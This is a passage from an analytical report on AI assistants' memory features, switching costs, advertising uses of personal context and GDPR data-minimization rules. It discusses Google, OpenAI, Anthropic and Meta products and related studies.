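Google's version, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models in an isolated part of the hardware so that nobody but the user, not even Google, should be able to read the data (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*). The user's device can check that the server is running the authentic software before sending anything. Google has also published a tamper-proof record of that software and the results of an independent audit.

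None of this limits how much data a feature uses, and neither does Apple's on-device index. A model in a sealed server could still put the lawyer's appointment into the draft. Sealing protects people from the company and some intruders, but it doesn't keep a badly chosen detail out of their own messages.

Better protection can lead to wider use. Until September 2026, Private AI Compute erased all context at the end of each task. Google then announced plans for a lasting memory in encrypted storage, with the keys held only on users' devices. For each request, the sealed server would briefly decrypt the memory, answer, save any new context and encrypt the memory again. Google says lists of facts and preferences do not give an assistant enough context for continuous help. The system would therefore keep more data, though with much better protection than an ordinary database offers.

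A company can combine the two approaches by selecting data on the device and processing it on a sealed server. MINIM already does the first part, sending only the selected data to a remote model. If that model ran on a sealed server, the user would disclose less and fewer people could read what was sent.

### How much convenience explains

Convenience is a good explanation when an outside developer wants the dinner reply to sound like the user and Gmail offers no access option between one thread and the whole mailbox. The Android study supports this innocent explanation, since many of the developers it covered were apparently trying to request less. Convenience also explains a lot about general assistants.

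Engineering convenience explains less when the same company runs both the feature and the service that holds the data. Google decides which permission scopes Gmail offers, and it can build its own features without them. If Google wanted "Help me write" to search only recent messages from the person the user is answering, coarse scopes wouldn't prevent it. Google already makes broad access less convenient for outside developers by requiring them to pass a review before they can read users' whole mailboxes.

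An unused permission is weak evidence that anyone wants to hoard data, because removing it takes work. This is partly true of retained data too, since someone has to write the code that deletes it. Kochar and colleagues, who also audited the privacy controls of 30 AI products, built prototypes that suggest keeping less data is feasible. In one, a writing assistant polishes an email to a manager about a raise. With no privacy preferences set, it keeps the draft, a record of the user's pauses and deletions, and its guesses about the user. With the preferences set, it keeps none of these and produces the same email, so the result didn't depend on keeping the data. The demonstration is small and doesn't show what such a change would cost a large company.

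Secondary use of data takes extra work, so convenience doesn't explain it. Someone has to build the system that turns conversations into advertising or training data. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined customized versions of ChatGPT that could call outside services, and found that developers had added an advertising service called AdIntelli to 3.5% of them.

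## Memory features and the cost of leaving

According to Premise 4, people stay with an assistant because a rival would start without their history. This fits best where one company has user context that a rival can't quickly get, most obviously what an assistant has remembered from months of conversation. Connecting an assistant to a calendar does little to keep a customer, because a user who has let ChatGPT read their calendar can easily let Claude read it too.

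### Four kinds of memory

Companies use the word "memory" for several functions.

- Requested memories are facts the user tells the assistant to save, such as "remember that I'm vegetarian".
- Automatic memories are facts the app saves although nobody asked it to.
- Chat reference lets the assistant use old conversations when a new request comes in. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, someone who once said they like Thai food asks what to have for lunch, and ChatGPT may take that into account.
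- A written profile is a running summary of the person, which software revises as new conversations come in.

Someone who changes assistants can easily tell the new one a fact they asked the old one to save. A profile is harder to replace, because the user didn't write it and may never have read it.

### From saved facts to running summaries

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. ChatGPT could save details when users asked it to or on its own. In one example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the child's birthday card. By September 2024, both free and paying users had the feature. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying user's past conversations, and in June it gave free users a lighter version that covered recent conversations.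 Memory was on by default everywhere except the European Union, according to BGR.

In June 2026, OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory feature around a written profile. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" combines information from many conversations, so memory depends less on users asking ChatGPT to remember things. OpenAI had already run this process for a year alongside saved memories, which tended to become outdated. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that paying users in the United States got the new version first and that free users were due to get it within weeks.

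Google started with memory that users wrote themselves. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026), which traces how companies have marketed memory, dates Gemini's "Saved info" to November 2024. Google presented it as a user manual that the user writes. Three months later, Gemini could also refer to past chats. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) compared the main assistants' help pages in September 2026 and found that Gemini's memory worked only for adults with a personal account who had activity saving turned on. Gemini also requires activity saving before it can read Gmail.

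Anthropic offered memory to Claude's paying users first, then to all users in March 2026. Syracuse University tells its staff and students that after each chat, Claude extracts details such as a person's role and preferences and adds them to a running summary. The feature is on by default, including on the free plan.

Meta announced a more personalized Meta AI in January 2025, and by the end of April it was marketing the assistant's new app as "built to get to know you". Gaertner notes that the sales pitch became more ambitious in those months. OpenAI had offered in 2024 to save people from repeating information, but by April 2025 Sam Altman was writing of AI systems that "get to know you over your life".

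### Deleting a memory

If a user mentions their divorce while asking ChatGPT for help with an email and ChatGPT saves that as a memory, deleting either the chat or the memory leaves the other in place. OpenAI tells users who want to remove the information to delete both, along with any mention of it in the memory summary, other chats, stored files or connected apps. A button labeled "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up the divorce less often but does not delete the information from its source.

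Turning memory off doesn't delete old chats, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user turns it back on. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. It also schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, but OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* makes exceptions for chats the company has already separated from the user's identity and for legal or security needs.

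Users also can't easily check that they have found everything a chatbot remembers about them. OpenAI says the memory summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* (July 2025), Joshi described asking ChatGPT what it knew about her personal life. The answer didn't fully match the list of saved memories in her settings. She also found no way to limit a memory to one kind of conversation, for example to keep health details out of work emails.

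### What ChatGPT had saved about 65 people

European law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied copies that 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, had requested and donated. Each user had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers found 2,050 records of ChatGPT updating its memory, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

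ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that" in the message that led to each entry, so they may have missed requests with unusual wording. Of the 65 people, 40 had apparently never asked ChatGPT to save anything, but it had saved something about each of them.

GPT-4o then sorted the entries by content.

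| What the entries contained | Share of entries | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, as EU law defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Data with special legal protection, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Something about a state of mind, such as a wish, belief or feeling | 52% | 97% |

Names and details of people's economic and social lives were the most common personal data. About 35% of participants had health information in memory. OpenAI had promised in its launch post to steer ChatGPT away from saving such details unless the user asked. Specially protected data appeared in 7% of entries, but users had asked ChatGPT to save only 4% of entries. If both counts are roughly right, ChatGPT must have saved some of the protected data without being asked.

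These figures may be rough. When two of the researchers labeled 100 entries for personal data themselves, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs only 74% of the time on average. The match was 93% for states of mind, but that category is very broad. Most of its entries recorded a preference or a goal, which anyone would expect an assistant to remember. Others were much more personal. One recorded that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another that marijuana helped the user slow down and not rush through tasks.

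The entries were mostly accurate. GPT-4o classified 77% as restating or paraphrasing something in the user's history and another 14% as following logically from it. The rest had weak support or none. For instance, after one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT recorded that they liked Nirvana.

The sample is small and covers only saved entries, not what ChatGPT could find by searching old chats. The data also predates the redesign of June 2026, which relies even less on requests. Still, the study helps with premise 4 because it indicates what someone would leave behind. Most of it is information they never decided to save, so they could not easily list it for a new assistant. But the 2,050 entries come to only about 32 per person, or perhaps two pages of text.

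### How a better model can lose

A switching cost is what a user loses by moving to a rival product. It can include money and time, but for AI products with memory features it is mainly a period of worse answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant saves its user 10 hours a month through its model and another 3 through what it remembers about them. A rival's better model saves 12 hours a month, but its memory starts empty. As the rival learns about the user, the monthly saving from its memory grows by half an hour each month until it also reaches 3 hours.

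| Month after switching | Hours saved by staying | Hours saved with the rival | Total gain from switching so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 12 | −1 |
| 2 | 13 | 12.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 13.5 | −1 |
| 5 | 13 | 14 | 0 |
| 6 | 13 | 14.5 | +1.5 |
| 7 | 13 | 15 | +3.5 |

The rival is the better choice for anyone who plans to use an assistant for more than five months. But people usually try a product for only a few days or weeks, and the rival is worse in the first month. Many will conclude that the old assistant understands them better and go back to it. Switching here sets a user back by at most an hour and a half, yet that can protect the older company from a model that saves two more hours every month.

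The user might also bring some of the old memory along. The rival then wins from the first month if

M × (1 − p) < B

where M is what the old memory is worth, p is the share of that worth which the user can transfer, and B is the advantage of the rival's model. With M at 3 hours and B at 2, the user needs to transfer just over a third.

The outcome depends on M, and the earlier experiments gave conflicting evidence about its size. History made a large difference in Hayashi and Shin's multiple-choice tests, but people who compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions slightly preferred the answers written without memory. If that preference is typical, M is small for most people, and they should switch quickly to a better model. M may be large for someone who has spent a year on one project with the same assistant.

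Whether users switch also depends on how much they believe memory improves the answers. Vonk, who has set up projects, instructions and connections in Claude, writes that the better an assistant knows someone, the less they want to switch. A company benefits from users' belief in the memory even when it adds little to the answers.

### "The unique context that they can see"

A company rarely tells its customers that it hopes leaving will be hard, so documents written for other readers are more useful here.

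OpenAI's plan for ChatGPT in the first half of 2025 became public as an exhibit in the American government's antitrust case against Google. The list of exhibits in the Justice Department's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025) dates the plan to December 2, 2024. In it, OpenAI sets out to turn ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" that "knows you, understands what you care about", as quoted by Futurism. Another passage, quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT future just revealed*, describes an assistant that "deeply understands you and is your interface to the internet".

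OpenAI saw knowledge of the user as central to the product, but it is less clear whether it also saw that knowledge as a way to keep customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* reports that the plan called for two "moats", or advantages that protect a company from competitors. Both are redacted in the public version. Memory could have been one of them, but so could a search index, which OpenAI also wanted to build. The plan lists OpenAI's existing advantages as fast growth, the brand, leads in research and computing power, and the staff. The list doesn't include what ChatGPT knew about its users, though memory was less than a year old at the time.

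OpenAI had good reason to want an advantage that didn't depend on having the best model. In July 2025, analysts at the bank JPMorgan called its lead in model development an "increasingly fragile moat" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI faces an 'increasingly fragile moat,' JPMorgan says*). Models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched or beaten OpenAI's on some tests, and OpenAI had cut the price of one model by 80% after a Google model overtook it in user rankings. About three quarters of OpenAI's revenue came from consumer subscriptions, which people can cancel whenever another company offers a better model.

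Mark Zuckerberg came closer to stating premise 4 in January 2026. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), he told investors that much of what makes agents valuable is "the unique context that they can see". He listed people's history, interests, content and relationships as examples, and said he believed Meta could therefore provide "a uniquely personal experience".

By "unique" he probably meant context that Meta's competitors can't see, though he might only have meant that each person's context differs from everyone else's. He was explaining to shareholders why Meta would do well, and context available to every competitor would be no reason to buy Meta's shares. On the same call, Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said that personalized responses had increased engagement in early tests. She gave no figures, but this is about the most direct support any company has offered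 for premise 2 in an assistant.

### Keeping context away from rivals

Context is unique only if rivals cannot get it. Some context is unique because only one company has it, such as Meta's full record of what a person watches on Instagram. In other cases, the company that stores the data decides who else may read it.

In 2025, Slack, the workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, changed its terms to bar outside developers from exporting messages in bulk. An outside company could therefore no longer build an assistant around its own copy of an employer's Slack history. Facebook had also moved in stages from open to tightly controlled access for developers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, attribute this to Facebook's growing awareness of how valuable the data was to competitors.

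Such restrictions can also protect people. Facebook sharply tightened its rules after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained millions of users' data through an outside app. Someone who sends a friend a dinner invitation would presumably be glad if fewer companies could copy it. A restriction is better evidence of a commercial motive if the company uses the same data to build a competing AI product, as Salesforce does with Slack.

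OpenAI warned in its plan that Apple, Google and Microsoft could push their own assistants without giving users fair alternatives. So far, the largest holders of personal mail have been more open than OpenAI feared, and ChatGPT can connect to both Gmail and iCloud mail. If that continues, running a mail service will give a company less of an advantage over other assistants, although Google can still build features such as Suggested Replies directly into Gmail.

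### Bringing memories from another assistant

On March 2, 2026, Anthropic released a tool for importing memories from other chatbots into Claude. MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026) explains that Anthropic supplies a prompt for the user to paste into the old chatbot. In it, the user says they are moving to another service and asks for a list of stored memories and other context from past conversations. The user then copies the answer into Claude, so Anthropic needs no agreement with the other company. Later that month, Google released a similar tool for Gemini.

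OpenAI would find this hard to prevent. People have a good reason to ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, and OpenAI invites them to do so. If ChatGPT refused to answer users who seemed to be leaving, they could reword the question.

The transfer may be incomplete, because the old chatbot writes the list and can leave things out, as Joshi's experience suggests. It also covers only what can be written as text, so users have to set up projects, uploaded files and connections to other services again. Vonk thought this was the part that would keep people from switching.

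But a short text may be enough. In Hayashi and Shin's test, a short summary kept most of the benefit of the full history, and in the invented example above, a third would do. The summaries did badly with requests to forget something, though, so an imported memory might bring back a preference the user had withdrawn.

People were also willing to move before the tool existed. Anthropic offered it, along with free memory, after several days of what the company called "unprecedented demand" from new users, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). ChatGPT had been collecting memories for two years by then, but that had not stopped those people from trying Claude. Some of them probably kept using ChatGPT too. Vonk has used Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and Lichtenberg reports that large businesses increasingly buy models from several companies,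 partly to avoid depending on one. Someone who splits their conversations among three assistants gives none of them a full history, so they lose less by dropping one.

All this counts against a strong version of premise 4, in which memory traps people. A weaker version is still plausible, because companies act as though memory helps them keep customers. Bloomberg reports that Anthropic gave free users memory to keep its new users. The changes it announced made ChatGPT easier to leave, but also started building a history that would make Claude harder to leave. However, Anthropic's help page covers exporting memory from Claude as well as importing it.

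### Whether portability reduces the push for context

On this argument, portability should weaken a company's incentive to save personal details, because users who can take their history with them have less reason to stay.

But portability affects only one of the motives. A company may still want the detail because it improves answers, raises a metric or helps sell advertising. An import tool also gives a new assistant in one minute what would otherwise take months to gather. And if anyone can copy two pages of memories, companies that want an advantage will look for context that is harder to condense, such as photos, screen activity and a record of someone's friends. OpenAI kept adding sources of personal data after the import tools appeared, so portability didn't prevent the expansion, though this doesn't prove that portability caused it.

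Portability also spreads data, because copying a list out of ChatGPT doesn't delete the original. Two companies then hold the list, and the user has to follow two sets of deletion rules. The list can also contain things the user never meant to save. In the donated data, over half the participants had specially protected information in memory. Someone who pastes the whole list without reading it may pass on sensitive details, such as the name of their divorce lawyer, along with ordinary ones, such as being vegetarian.

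However, the import tools also give people an unusual chance to check what they are handing over. The list arrives as ordinary text before the new company has it, so the user can read it and remove details such as the mention of a lawyer. A user who does this and then deletes the old memories and chats ends up with less personal data in fewer places than before. This takes some effort, and most people will probably paste the list without checking it.

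### Context that the user keeps and lends

Wang and colleagues propose a more thorough change, in which users keep their own context and lend it to an agent when they need help. Their main argument is that no company has a complete record of a person's life. Amazon knows what someone bought but not whether it was a gift, and Google doesn't know what they watched on Netflix. Competition, privacy law and users' reluctance keep companies from pooling their records. Only the user can combine them, and many services already let people download their data. Until recently, few people could do much with gigabytes of downloaded files, but now a language model can read them.

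In a test of the idea, 15 participants downloaded their own records from services such as Amazon and Google. An agent built on Claude then had to pick what each person would buy on Amazon over the next three months from a list that also included 40 products they didn't buy. With a year of Amazon records alone, its top five choices included at least one real purchase 86.6% of the time. Adding Google searches and YouTube history raised this to 90.0%.

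In a second task, the agent recommended YouTube videos, and participants judged them without knowing which data it had used. Adding records from Google Search, Amazon and Twitter raised the share of videos they wanted to watch from 53.3% to 61.6%. For videos outside their usual interests, the share rose from 45.3% to 58.3%.

These results support premise 1 more than they support user control, because they show that records from more places improve recommendations, and a company with the same records could presumably do just as well. They also show how much additional data helps: a year of someone's searches and viewing improved purchase predictions by 3.4 percentage points.

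The proposal would make switching easier, since a user could lend the same records to a different agent the next day. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent runs on an AI company's servers, that company can see a fuller picture of the person than Amazon or Google ever had. In the experiment, participants kept the original files on their own computers and removed or disguised sensitive information before the agent processed the files. Wang and colleagues hope that models will eventually run on people's own devices, with sealed servers for harder tasks.

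When a user lends records to an assistant, the loan also has to end. If the assistant keeps notes on what it has read, the user has in effect given the records away and has a new reason not to switch to another assistant. In the dinner invitation example, the user could share only the word "busy", which would work with any assistant and leave it very little to remember.

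## Advertising and other ways to earn money from context

A person's accumulated context can help a company sell subscriptions or advertising (the second half of premise 4), even if it does nothing to stop that person from leaving. Many people first suspect advertising as the cause of broad access, and they have some reason to. Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails* puts advertising at 73% of the 2025 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. But if advertising were the main cause, companies that earn little from it should ask for much less personal data.

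### Three ways an ad can use context

Suppose someone who has booked a hotel in Lisbon asks an assistant what to do nearby. The company that runs the assistant could use this information for advertising in three ways.

- It could match an ad to the current question, for example by showing one for a Lisbon boat tour next to the answer. This takes only the question and the answer, and the company could forget both afterwards.
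- It could choose ads from a stored profile. If it saves the fact that this person is going to Lisbon in May, it can show them ads for luggage for weeks, including in its other products.
- It could pass data to advertisers, for example by giving the tour operator the person's name and travel dates.

Matching an ad to a question can involve far more personal data with an AI assistant than with traditional search, where ads depended heavily on the words the user typed. If someone asks Google's AI Mode for "things to do near my hotel", it can get the hotel's name from a booking email. An ad for a tour on the same street then fits the answer only because software read the email. Digital Trends, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026), describes the same process, in which emails influence the answer, which then influences the ads.

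An advertiser can also learn something about a person without receiving any data from the company. If a tour operator pays to reach only people who are about to visit Lisbon, it can infer that anyone who clicks the ad is probably going there.

### What a stored fact is worth

Once the model has recommended a boat tour, the booking email has done its job. For advertising, the fact in it can go on earning money. A rough formula is

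value = N × (p₁ − p₀) × b

where N is the number of ads the person sees while the fact is still relevant, p₁ and p₀ are the chances of a click on each ad with and without the fact, and b is what an advertiser pays for a click.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person sees 300 ads before the trip, that knowing about the trip raises the chance of a click from 1% to 1.2%, and that advertisers pay $1 per click. The fact is then worth 300 × 0.002 × $1, or 60 cents. A single ad next to the original answer would bring in 5 cents on average, even if 5% of people clicked on it. A hundred million such facts would be worth $60 million. Knowing about the Lisbon trip loses its value when the person gets home, but knowing that they have a toddler is useful for years.

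Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fast Company Middle East that email reveals travel plans, purchases and life events, which often predict behavior better than browsing does. The same article describes a test by David Pierce of The Verge, in which Google's Spark agent used Gmail to work out the exact ages of Pierce's two children and his wife's dietary preferences. The test did not involve ads, but a toy company would pay to know the children's ages. Lai's remark is an analyst's judgment, and Google does not appear to have published how much email would add to its advertising income.

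### Google's promise about Gmail

Google used to scan the mail in free Gmail accounts to choose ads, but it did not scan the mail of businesses that paid for its office software, as Vanian (2017) explains in *Google Will Stop Scanning Emails for Advertising Purposes*. The practice drew lawsuits and steady criticism. On June 23, 2017, the head of Google's cloud business, Greene (2017), announced in *As G Suite gains traction in the enterprise* that the scanning would end later that year. After that, Greene wrote, the contents of free accounts "will not be used or scanned for any ads personalization". Gmail kept showing ads, but Google chose them using other data, such as searches and YouTube activity.

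The pledge seems to have been partly a business decision. SiliconANGLE (2017) reports that Google's business-software arm pushed for it because companies often confused the rules for paid and free Gmail. More than 3 million companies were paying for the software by then. Google therefore gave up a source of advertising data about users of free Gmail partly to help it sell to businesses.

In May 2021, Google repeated that it never used content from Gmail, Photos or Drive for ads, according to MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026). Google's privacy policy also ruled out showing "personalized ads based on your content" from those three services.

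Personal Intelligence, which lets Google's AI search people's mail and photos, raised doubts about whether this rule would last. When Google opened it to all American users in March 2026, the company said that people who had connected their apps would see no ads in AI Mode for now. It also said it expected ads to work similarly for them later, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026). Some months afterwards, Fast Company asked whether Google was using Personal Intelligence to target ads elsewhere, such as in ordinary searches. A spokesperson replied, "that's not the case today."

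The current version of Google's *Privacy Policy* took effect on October 16, 2026. It keeps the old rule but adds an exception: "unless you choose to make data from these services available" to other Google products that "support personalized ads". The change got little attention until Sood (2026) reported it a week later in *Google makes a privacy policy exception*.

*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by a privacy community in Taiwan, found other changes. Google added a sentence saying that Search may process data from connected apps to personalize content, including ads. It also added "personalized content from Google services" to the list of things its ads reflect, which already included people's "interests and activity". TechSpot believes this is the first time since 2017 that Google's policy has allowed any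 use of the inbox for ads.

### Who the exception covers

Most Gmail content is still outside the exception. The exception covers adults who are signed in to a personal Google account and have connected Gmail or Photos to Google Search. In April 2026, Google also required the settings that save a user's activity and personalize Search to be on. For mail, it told users to turn on a Gmail setting that lets other Google products use their messages.

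People who had connected Gmail earlier in the year, when AI Mode showed them no ads, automatically came under the exception on October 16. They can disconnect the apps or turn off personalized ads in the My Ad Center menu, but if they only turn off personalized ads, AI Mode may continue to read their mail.

Connecting Gmail only to the Gemini app has a different effect. Google says it does not use Gemini chats for ads, and Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, confirms that this includes mail and photos reached through the app. Ghedin (2026), in *Blink and you missed it*, instead reads the new wording as covering anything shared with Gemini. The separation between Gemini chats and ads may not last, because in late November Google was planning to let AI Mode draw on those chats, and it isn't clear whether Google's promise will apply to what AI Mode takes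 from them.

### What Google says in reply

Google told Ars Technica that connecting apps is optional. It said that ads will continue to reflect the question, the answer and the user's interests, and that it will not base them directly on the user's Gmail inbox or Photos library. Google also says that advertisers have no access to either, and that it does not personalize ads using sensitive categories such as health, religion, race or sexual orientation.

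The word "directly" matters because Google's help page says that Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from a person's mail and photos to personalize their experience, and adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads." A summary of a short email can be the email itself, so a friend's message that says only "Dinner on Friday at seven?" would presumably be included almost in full. Google has a fair point that it does not scan the inbox for things to advertise, but whatever its AI retrieves to answer a question can still affect the ads.

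Google's rules allow it to match ads to the current answer and use stored data to choose them, but not to give advertisers users' email messages. MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, AI Mode was showing listings labeled "Sponsored" in the middle of its answers. By October, Google was testing ads for people with connected apps. Dobler's *Google testet AI-Mode-Anzeigen mit Daten aus Gmail und Fotos* (2026) reports that these tests use hints from Gmail, Calendar and Photos.

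AI Mode's answers also go into the user's Search Services History, which Google uses to personalize ads. When Shah disconnected Gmail and Photos, Shah saw a warning that Google could still use the data it had already collected, including for ads. Sood notes that deleting the original email may not prevent this either.

### Meta and ChatGPT

Since December 2025, Meta has used what people say to its AI tools to personalize ads and other content on Facebook and Instagram, without users having to connect anything. The ads draw on a stored profile, so someone who asks Meta AI about hiking trails could see an ad for boots on Instagram the next day. Naidu (2026), in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, reports that Meta excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and that users elsewhere cannot opt out.

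A coalition of 36 civil society groups, almost all American, asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to suspend the program, treat it as an unfair and deceptive practice, and make Meta disclose its risk assessments. The groups also supported a proposed ban on making money from minors' data.

Meta also offers its assistant in the European Union, where it does not use people's chats for ads, so the assistant evidently works without it. Where Meta does use chats this way, advertising is a second use for data it would have received anyway.

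OpenAI shows ads to people on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. Its first advertising-technology partner was Criteo, according to The Keyword's *Google Outlines AI Ads Strategy as Gemini Hits 750M Users*. When OpenAI began testing the ads in February 2026, it said it would choose them using the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier interactions with ads. Past chats that help ChatGPT give better answers can therefore also help OpenAI choose ads. OpenAI also said that advertisers would not receive anyone's chats, chat history, memories or personal details, only totals such as views and clicks.

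Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, pulled back from its advertising experiments, partly because of concerns about users' trust.

### Subscriptions and purchases by agents

Personal context can also help sell subscriptions. Google, for example, offered Personal Intelligence in AI Mode to subscribers before anyone else. This gives a company good reason to seek any data that makes a plan more attractive. But subscribers pay the same each month however much of their mail the software reads, and reading more takes more computing power, so a subscription gives the company no reason to read data that doesn't improve the product or make it more appealing.

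Agents that buy things could bring in more money. On Meta's earnings call in July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg predicted that within five years billions of people would have a personal agent "that understands your goals" and works on their health, finances, relationships and careers. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents* (2026) reports that more than a million businesses were already using Meta's business agents to answer customers and complete sales on WhatsApp and Messenger. The Brazilian car rental company Movida has one that handles a booking from start to finish. Google also set out plans for shopping by agents in February, when it introduced a new kind of shopping ad in AI Mode, according to PPC Land (2026).

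If a company's agent booked the Lisbon boat tour for $100 and the company took a 10% commission, it would earn $10. That is more than 16 times the revenue from weeks of ads based on the stored fact in the earlier example. A company that earns commissions this way has a strong reason to know what people are about to buy.

The purchase needs very little context, though. To rent someone a car, Movida needs the dates, the pickup location and a means of payment, but not access to their mail. Broad context is more useful earlier, for suggesting a car to someone who hasn't yet thought of renting one. Commissions could also create a conflict of interest. An agent might favor the tour that pays it the most, and the more it knows about the user, the more persuasively it could recommend that tour.

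### Companies that don't depend on advertising

If advertising explained why AI features are given broad access to personal data, products with other sources of income should use much less of it. The table compares five such products.

| Product | Main source of income | Personal data it can use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Mode in Google Search | Advertising | Gmail, Photos and Wallet, if connected |
| Meta AI | Advertising | Activity and relationships on Meta's services |
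| ChatGPT | Subscriptions, with some advertising | Past chats, files, mail, text messages, health records and finances |
| Claude | Subscriptions and sales to businesses | Past chats and connected apps |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Subscriptions paid by employers | An organization's files, emails, meetings and chats |

ChatGPT has the longest list, even though its main income is subscriptions. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Google and Meta already hold a great deal of personal data and have less need to ask for it. Still, advertising can't be the whole cause of broad access, because Microsoft built a system that indexes an entire organization's work to sell software to employers.

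A company can also fit more than one category in the table, because it can sell subscriptions with one product and advertising with another. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, shares data with other Microsoft businesses to show people more relevant ads, as Naidu points out. This is a different collection of data from the one Copilot searches.

The timing is also evidence against advertising as the reason for broad access. ChatGPT had memory two years before it had ads, and OpenAI gave the broader versions of memory to paying users first, including people on plans that show no ads.

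Gmail is an even better test, because for nine years Google ruled out using its contents for ads. In the 2017 post announcing that pledge, Greene also praised Smart Reply, which suggested short answers to emails. Gmail's reply features gained access to past mail and Drive files while the rule was in force, and Google still rules out using what "Help me write" finds there for ads. So selling ads based on the mail doesn't explain why a feature that drafts replies can read so much of it, unless Google was planning to change the rule. Google could still have an indirect motive, since people who use Gmail more also see more of the ads in it.

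A company can also build access for one reason and later find another use for it. Google's statement in March shows that, when it opened Personal Intelligence to free users, it already expected to show ads to people with connected apps. Answering free users' questions costs Google money, and they pay no subscription to cover it. Advertising therefore better explains why Google offered the system to everyone than why the company built it.

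Advertising is an even better explanation for why companies keep data after a task is finished. They have other reasons too, since Google also keeps Gemini chats, which it doesn't use for ads. But AI Mode doesn't need a saved copy of the Lisbon booking to answer the user's next question, because the email is still in Gmail and the software can look it up again. If Google deleted the copy after each answer, its answers would be almost as good, but it would lose most of the 60 cents.

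## Data minimization in privacy law

In the European Union, a company needs a legal reason to keep a copy of the Lisbon booking after answering the question. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, limits how much personal data a company may use and for what purposes. A company that breaks the GDPR's basic principles risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

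### What the GDPR requires

Three of its provisions bear most directly on AI features.

- Article 5(1)(b) sets out purpose limitation. A company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not go on to use it in ways incompatible with them.
- Article 5(1)(c) sets out data minimization. Personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes.
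- Article 25 makes both into design duties. By default, a product may use only the data necessary for each specific purpose, and this covers how much data the company collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps the data and how accessible the data is.

Whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one depends on how closely the two are linked, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and safeguards such as encryption.

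Necessity is stricter than usefulness. If a less intrusive method would work about as well, the more intrusive one isn't necessary. Companies' own representatives accept this. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025) comes from a think tank inside the law firm Hunton, with more than 85 member companies among its funders, and it describes necessary data as "essential, not merely useful". It proposes a test in five steps:

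1. Define the specific purpose and how to measure success.
2. Show that less intrusive alternatives fall short.
3. Show that the chosen amount of data is needed, partly by checking what happens with less.
4. Keep the data only as long as it is needed.
5. Make someone responsible for the decision and review it regularly.

The third step includes asking whether more data brings proportionate improvements or whether "returns flatten". Companies seldom measure this marginal value of data when they test personalization.

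A company also needs a legal basis for using personal data. The usual ones are the person's consent, the need to perform a contract with them, and a "legitimate interest" of the company that the person's interests don't outweigh. Minimization applies whichever basis the company chooses, so even if a user consents to mailbox access, the company may use only the messages it needs for the stated purpose.

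Data minimization rules apply to searching data as well as storing it, because the GDPR counts retrieval and consultation as processing. A system that searches ten years of mail and shows the model three messages has therefore processed far more than three messages. It is less clear whether the rules cover a permission that a feature never uses, though Article 25 does mention the accessibility of data.

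### Three rulings on what is necessary

The EU's Court of Justice interprets the GDPR, and national courts apply its interpretation to the facts. Three recent rulings concern personalization that a company did not need.

*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) arose after the German competition authority barred Meta from requiring Facebook users to let it combine their Facebook data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites. Meta argued that it needed the data to fulfill its contract with users, because it had promised them personalized content and services that worked smoothly together.

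The Court held that data is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to something central to that contract. It accepted that personalized content may be useful to people but doubted that a social network needs it, since Meta could offer an equivalent service without it. It also doubted that Meta needed to link its services, because people can use Instagram without Facebook. If a contract bundles several services that can work separately, a court has to assess each one on its own.

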